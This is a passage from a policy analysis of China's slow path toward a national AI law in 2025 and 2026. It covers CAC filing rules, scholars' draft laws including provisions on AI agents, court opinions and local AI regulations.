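Both officials and outsiders support the argument that AI changes too quickly for a statute. Wang's phased approach rests partly on this argument. In its 2025 plan, the State Council also tells ministries to gain experience through trials where conditions for a law are not yet mature, an instruction that applies to legislation in general. Yao Xu of Fudan University, in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), recommends "moving fast in small steps" because the wider effects of a new technology may take about ten years to appear.

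Regulators can write and revise ministry rules quickly. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules on AI companions, chatbots that imitate a human relationship, and it issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. Between the two versions, the drafters narrowed the rules to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, replaced a duty to have a person take over in a crisis with a softer duty to intervene, and banned virtual partners for minors. A bill usually spends more than four months in the legislature alone.

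The generative AI rules were in heavy use too. Carnegie counts 64 services filed in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and about 446 more were filed in 2025, going by the CAC's year-end total. With filings growing this fast, the CAC had little practical need for a statute. In April 2026 the law firm Han Kun said the regulatory system for AI had "basically taken shape".

Zhang Linghan, the lead drafter of one of the 2024 bills, now presents China's piecemeal approach as a strength. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) contrasts a single overarching law with China's rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems. She may still support her draft, but her account shows how respectable the piecemeal approach had become, even among people who had proposed an alternative.

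The existence of working rules is the explanation that best fits the record. It accounts for the lack of urgency throughout the period without assuming that anyone in Beijing had turned against a law. Its weakness is that the rules work mainly for the regulator. They leave liability for injuries unsettled, and the growth in filings shows that the procedure can handle many applications, but not that it makes the services safer.

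### Ministries and the European example

Rivalry between agencies is the explanation with the least direct evidence. Carnegie describes the planning ministry as rising to challenge the CAC's dominance of AI policy after 2022. Among other evidence, it notes that the ministry signed the Interim Measures second, after the CAC, and that the order of signatures reflects influence. Carnegie lists the lead agency from early 2025 as "TBD". A law that has to name a regulator would be hard to write while agencies were still competing to lead. But neither Carnegie nor any official gives an example of a ministry blocking the bill.

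The State Council's 2025 plan requires a drafter to get agreement from the responsible bodies when a bill affects the division of work between departments, administrative licences, public funding or tax incentives. Version 2.0 of the CASS draft proposed a new national office, licences and tax credits, so it would have needed agreement in at least three of these areas. The plan also directs the Ministry of Justice to take serious disagreements to a higher level so that they do not drag on indefinitely, which suggests that some do. But the plan applies to every bill, and many others got through. Seven agencies had also agreed on the Interim Measures, perhaps because those left each agency's powers unchanged.

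Second thoughts about following Europe are easier to document. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. That July, Wang compared the European, American and Chinese approaches at length and said that China should not blindly follow other countries. In *人工智能立法* (2024), Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, scholars at Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, wanted China to learn from the European act but set clear safety limits so that "pan-securitisation", treating everything as a security matter, would not hurt industry.

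Doubts about the European act were a reason to write a different law. The CASS drafters had already chosen a negative list over graded risk categories, and Xu and Zhang still called for legislation, partly because China's existing rules left it unclear which bodies were responsible. The doubts probably made officials less hurried, but they cannot on their own explain why the State Council took its own bill off the list.

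### "Not ripe"

In April 2026, weeks before the State Council promised in May to speed up work on an AI law, state media carried two articles opposing one. Concordia AI mentions them in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). One argued that conditions were "not ripe" for unified national legislation, and the other that a systematic AI law was "not advisable". They objected that a statute would be too rigid to keep up with the technology. Views in state media carry more weight than ordinary commentary, but they are not government decisions, and the State Council's May plans suggest that these articles did not represent its position.

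Others made the simpler argument that AI is not yet understood well enough to regulate. Edesess (2026), in *We don't know enough yet about AI to regulate it*, quotes Fu Hongyu, a policy lead at the technology company Alibaba, who told a Hong Kong conference on 11 April that "we do not know what is going on and where the technology is going". This is a weak argument against an AI law in China because it applies equally to the CAC's existing reviews of chatbots before launch, which would continue with or without a statute.

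Supporters had a good answer to the objection that a law would be too rigid. On 9 April scholars at Nanjing University published a 13-page draft "basic law", less than half the length of the CASS and Zhang drafts. It sets out principles and leaves the details to lower-ranking rules, which ministries can change quickly. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had argued in 2025 for a basic law alongside three separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. China's filing system already works in a similar way. Its numerical tests changed between 2024 and 2025, and the Interim Measures did not need to be rewritten.

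Academics had leaned towards a law for some time. When Yang and colleagues published their essays in 2024, the journal's editors called faster AI legislation the mainstream view among scholars, but noted that its aims, structure and rules remained in dispute. Fu, Chang and Su (2026), in *智能之治*, later criticised the existing rules because each addresses a single problem at a single point and no higher-ranking AI law ties them together.

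The rigidity objection is therefore much stronger against a long, detailed statute than against a short one. But if a short law left the whole procedure to departmental rules, the CAC would gain a firmer legal basis for its review, while companies that file, like the one in Hangzhou, could still face a review with no deadline and no written reasons.

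## Drafting resumes, April to December 2026

### The two plans of 11 May

On 11 May 2026 the State Council again committed itself to AI legislation, in the preface to its annual legislative plan but not in the list of bills. It promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). In the 2025 plan, it had promised only to advance "legislative work". "Comprehensive" (综合性) most naturally means one statute for the whole field.

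The annex lists 14 bills for submission to the NPC Standing Committee and 28 more in preparation, none of them on AI. The broadcasting and pharmacist bills, which were listed with the AI law in 2023, are still in preparation. The annex names drafters only for the 14 bills due for submission, so it doesn't show which ministry would draft an AI law.

An unlisted bill could still appear, because the last part of the annex allows projects urgently needed to develop "new productive forces", the official term for advanced industry, and any that the Communist Party's Central Committee or the State Council assigns. An AI law would easily fit either category.

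The preface also includes a promise to improve legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, network security and supply chains, and on important uses of AI. The State Council is therefore continuing with piecemeal rules while it works on a general law. Either could give filing a higher legal rank.

The Standing Committee published its own plan on the same day, keeping its 2025 wording and again listing AI as a preparatory item. Phoebe Zhang, in *What do China’s plans for ‘comprehensive’ new AI law mean for future of technology?*, described this as the third year in a row that the legislature had listed AI legislation for review. That overstates what a preparatory listing commits the legislature to do. Her claim that the State Council's language is the most detailed so far is better supported.

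### Official statements from June to November

On 29 June Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that called for a tiered system and better rules on ethics, "testing, and certification". Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) concludes that "Beijing is getting ready to gate model releases". That may be right, but "testing, and certification" could mean either voluntary certification or compulsory tests, and the CAC already gates the launch of public chatbots. Testing models that never reach the public, such as one that the Hangzhou company uses only in its own offices, would be a bigger change.

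The planning ministry came closer to naming a bill on 31 July, when its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said the ministry would speed up the legislative process for the "AI law" (人工智能法), Securities Times (2026) reported. He said this at the end of a list of plans for industry, including more basic research and new centres for trying out AI applications.

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the ministry's high-technology department, called the planned legislation "foundational" as well as comprehensive. According to Caixin, Wang said the ministry would draw on China's experience of governing AI to build the "four beams and eight pillars" (the main frame of a traditional house) of an AI legal system. Work on narrower rules for data, computing power, algorithms and particular uses would continue at the same time. This sounds more like a short basic law, with other rules supplying the detail,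 than like the long CASS draft, though one adjective and one metaphor are thin evidence.

Liu Taizong of the Supreme People's Procuratorate told a forum in Wuzhen that prosecutors would work with legislative and administrative bodies on legal frameworks "such as the AI law" (China Daily, *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth*, 2026).

By early November, officials were speaking of an AI law as something they intended to pass, but no official draft had appeared. The planning ministry's repeated statements suggest that it has a large part in the work, though not necessarily that it is the drafter.

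### Nanjing University's basic law

Among the scholars' drafts, Nanjing University's April text comes closest to a foundational law and leaves the details to lower-ranking rules. AI Safety in China describes two tiers of risk in the draft. Article 25 prohibits AI uses that harm national security, support terrorism, seriously violate human dignity or manipulate minors, as well as large-scale unlawful discrimination and surveillance. Article 26 classifies AI activities as high-risk if they affect life, safety, major property or fundamental rights, or if they use AI in critical infrastructure, courts, law enforcement by government agencies, education, employment, finance or healthcare.

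Article 26 also covers systems whose capacity for "social mobilization", mass dissemination or deep synthesis could cause systemic risk. This resembles the filing test in Article 17 of the Interim Measures, so a popular chatbot could be high-risk under the Nanjing draft for much the same reason that it has to file today.

Later articles set duties for developers, providers, deployers and users, give rights to people affected by AI, and limit the state's own use of AI. AI Safety in China reports no filing or licensing procedure. The CAC would presumably continue to write the filing procedure itself, but it still could not create a licence. Lawmakers would have to use the basic law to require permission for high-risk services. Otherwise the dispute over whether filing is effectively a licence would continue under the new statute.

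### Zhejiang University's three scales

Zhejiang University released version 1.0 of a fourth scholars' draft on 24 September. The team visited more than 20 AI companies and large internet firms in Hangzhou and cut its text from 174 articles to 99 over almost half a year, according to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said the draft responds to company complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many pre-launch procedures and heavy burdens on smaller firms.

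Companies have some reason to complain, because a developer may have to complete ethics reviews as well as the CAC's filing. In April the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued final rules that require companies to set up ethics committees, which must review AI projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects need a further review by outside experts.

The draft does not rely on a list of dangerous products. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital law, argues that risk comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliably it thinks and what people ask it to do. The draft measures each of these on its own scale:

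| Scale | Main factors | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (能) | Autonomy, access to tools, ability to change its digital or physical surroundings | Assisted processing; limited automation; high automation; autonomous execution |
| Cognitive maturity (智) | Accuracy, robustness, correction of errors, explainability, scope for human takeover | Basic; general; higher; highly controlled |
| Task (事) | Interests at stake, severity and reversibility of harm, number and vulnerability of people affected | Low, general or high impact |

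Sun gives the example of a system that analyses medical images very quickly but reasons poorly about rare and difficult diseases. A hospital could safely use it for routine scans, but using it for the hardest diagnoses would be a mismatch. Sun would move an underperforming system to easier work instead of scrapping it. Some uses would be illegal whatever their level of impact.

*中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, makes the case for this approach. It argues that people who demand early, strict and general regulation treat AI as a single thing, and that a law built only around a list of risks may not keep up as the technology's abilities develop. This is a fair criticism of any fixed list, including the negative list in the CASS draft, but a company can check a list to see whether it is covered. Under the Zhejiang draft, it would have to work out which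 of 48 possible combinations of levels applies to it, and Sun acknowledges that the drafters still need to decide how to test cognitive maturity and how large a gap counts as a mismatch.

The effect on filing is uncertain. Sun speaks of "graded entry" (分级准入), with different thresholds for different levels, which could let simple products launch with fewer steps. Red Star News describes assessments but no filing or licensing procedure. Each assessment would apply to a specific version, use and environment, and would have to be repeated when the system or task changed. Developers could face more steps than now if a regulator had to approve every assessment. Letting companies assess themselves would be much less of a burden, but it would also put a much weaker check on their judgement.

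The high-impact tier also needs tighter wording. The draft presumes that a task is high-impact if it involves education, health, liberty, employment, public safety or one of several other interests. Read literally, this could include the homework helper built on the Hangzhou company's model, which today needs only local registration. The drafters presumably had decisions such as school admissions in mind.

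### AI agents in version 2.0

Version 2.0 followed six weeks later, on 7 November, with new rules on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (杨, 2026) explains the rules mostly with examples of takeaway orders. A user who asks an agent to compare two restaurants has not authorised it to buy a meal. If the user sets a budget and lets the agent choose, the agent does not exceed its authority just because it picks an expensive dish.

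Providers would have to make clear a task's purpose, limits and duration, and obtain new authorisation before the agent went beyond them. Payments, deletion of important data and other actions with serious or irreversible effects would need human confirmation or limits set in advance. Users could stop a task midway, but this would not cancel an order that was already legally binding.

The draft distinguishes between permission to do a task, legal authority to make contracts in the user's name, and a platform's permission to enter its systems. A food-delivery platform that already lets its own agent place orders through an interface could not refuse another company's agent merely because that company was a rival. It could still impose reasonable conditions on security, capacity and cost. A platform with no such interface would not have to open one. The university and its partners separately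 published ten voluntary principles on these questions, which 张 (2026), in *打破AI“围墙花园” 智能体跨生态基础规则倡议在杭发布*, presents as a response to platforms' reluctance to cooperate.

If an agent caused a loss, each company involved would be liable according to its fault, control over the process and contribution to the harm. The company that served the user directly would have to accept the complaint, even if another company's model or tool had failed. Whoever held the relevant records would normally have 15 working days to answer a justified request for them.

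杨 mentions no filing rules, and filing largely does not check for these problems. The CAC's numerical tests measure a model's training data and its answers, so a chatbot could pass them all and later, when acting as an agent, pay the same bill twice. A ministry cannot decide by departmental rule when such a payment binds the user, so agents are one of the better practical reasons for a statute.

### Zhi Zhenfeng's conditions for a general law

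Zhi Zhenfeng, the CASS legal scholar, told Legal Daily in July that China should regulate particular fields first and pass a unified AI law when conditions are ripe. He said narrow rules have already dealt effectively with problems such as the misuse of facial recognition, and that industries differ so much that a law covering them all could end up as vague principles. Court cases, local legislation and experiments would meanwhile give national lawmakers experience to draw on.

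In Zhi's view, the right time for a general law depends on how well lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how existing rules and supervision work in practice. Knowing how industry uses AI would let them decide what to regulate and how strictly.

He does not say how to judge whether any of these conditions has been met. The last is probably the closest to being met, since the CAC has now filed more than a thousand services. The first could postpone a law indefinitely, because AI keeps changing. But his caution is widely shared. *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (钟, 2026) describes an early consensus among scholars that China cannot expect to write one comprehensive law in a single step.

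Zhi does not want filing to wait for all this. His priorities for the next three to five years include improving algorithm filing, transparency rules and security assessments, and raising them "at an appropriate time" (适时) from departmental rules to a higher legal rank. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an English version of the interview, says they would rise from "administrative regulations". This mistranslation obscures the difference in rank that determines whether an instrument can create a licence.

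He says he wants to give the system more authority and make it easier to enforce, which would help the regulator. He also wants regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out new products under supervision, and more tolerance for honest mistakes, but he does not call for deadlines, written reasons or a right to appeal. A higher-ranking filing rule could therefore protect applicants better, or just add larger fines to the same open-ended review.

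His other priorities include clearer liability for developers, providers and users, and rules on data ownership and the lawful use of training data. He thinks the lack of rules on data holds industry back most. Legal Daily also interviewed Dai Xin of Peking University, who wanted legislation to concentrate on a general framework. Part of that framework would set out who decides each matter and by what procedure, and a filing deadline would fit there.

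### The Supreme People's Court

On 7 September, with no AI Law yet in place, the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI disputes, covering deepfakes, false statements generated by AI, doxxing, algorithmic price discrimination, assisted driving and model training. This was close to the first step that Wang Hongyu had recommended in 2024. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University, who explained the opinions on China Central Television (2026), repeated Wang's slogan about the danger of failing to develop.

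According to Shen, creating a digital human with a real person's name, face or voice requires that person's permission. Courts can order a halt to unauthorized use before a full trial, which matters because a fake video can spread long before a judgment. When a car with assisted driving crashes, the driver, manufacturer and seller pay according to their share of responsibility, or equally if a court cannot determine the shares.

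The opinions also favour developers. A company is liable only if it was at fault, and Shen said that open-source developers can avoid liability because they release their work for free and cannot control how others use it. The CASS and Zhang drafts had both proposed relief for open source. But the opinions cannot replace everything in those drafts. For example, the Zhang draft's presumption of fault for critical AI would need a statute, because the Civil Code allows fault to be presumed only where a law provides for it.

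Court opinions also cannot give the Interim Measures a higher rank. Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted by 钟, says courts may use the measures in their reasoning about a provider's duty of care and industry standards, but not as the direct basis for deciding who owns a copyright or whether a developer infringed it. Zeng thinks rules on training data still depend on judicial interpretations, guiding cases and a revision of the Copyright Law.

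### Provinces and cities

Local legislatures have been even more active. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed regulations to promote AI in 2022. By mid-October 2026, Guangzhou was preparing for the third reading of its own regulation, and Jiangsu province, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached the first-reading stage, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine Outlook (瞭望). Guangdong province and Hangzhou had asked for public comments and expected first readings soon.

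The 2022 regulations focused on building an industry. The new drafts also bring together existing national requirements, including model safety assessments, algorithm filing, ethics reviews and content labels. 瞭望 describes an approach, adopted from Shenzhen and Shanghai, in which high-risk applications need assessment before use, while lower-risk ones need disclosure beforehand and control afterwards. Nanjing and Hangzhou would also allow limited trials of new products whose risks are still unclear.

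Some drafts go further than national rules. Jiangsu would require providers to explain, on request, algorithmic decisions that may affect people's rights in fields such as healthcare, finance and the courts. Hangzhou would tell companies not to use AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs. Its planning commission also gave open source a separate chapter in the draft, which 黄 (2026), in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见*, calls the first of its kind in China. The draft would create a liability exemption for open-source data and moderately widen the fair use of copyrighted training material, while protecting owners' lawful rights.

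The Zhejiang University team worked on the Hangzhou regulation while doing its research for the national draft, so local ideas have at least one route into the national debate. But repeating the filing duty in a local regulation does not change how the central CAC reviews a chatbot. People involved in the local drafting told 瞭望 that liability, citizens' rights and governance across regions still need national legislation. A company that sells the same service throughout China would also gain little from different AI rules in every city.

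### The Internet Information Services Measures

The State Council can also act without going through the NPC. Its 2026 plan includes a revision of the Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services, which the CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security are to draft. Unlike the AI law, the revision is on the plan's main list, as number 22 of 24 administrative regulations to write or revise during the year.

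The existing measures, which date from 2000, already use both kinds of control at issue in AI, requiring a licence for commercial internet information services and only a filing for non-commercial ones. As an administrative regulation, the revised text could combine licensing and filing in the same way for generative AI, or give the current filing procedure a stronger legal basis, with its own deadlines and penalties. It could do either without settling copyright, liability or the other questions that make a general law slow to write.

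The plan gives only the revision's title and drafters, so it is unclear whether the revision will cover generative AI filing. It could, because the CAC is one of the drafters, runs the filing system and has the most to gain from raising the system's legal rank. If the revision leaves filing out, the Hangzhou company will keep filing its chatbot under the 2023 Interim Measures until the State Council or the legislature acts.
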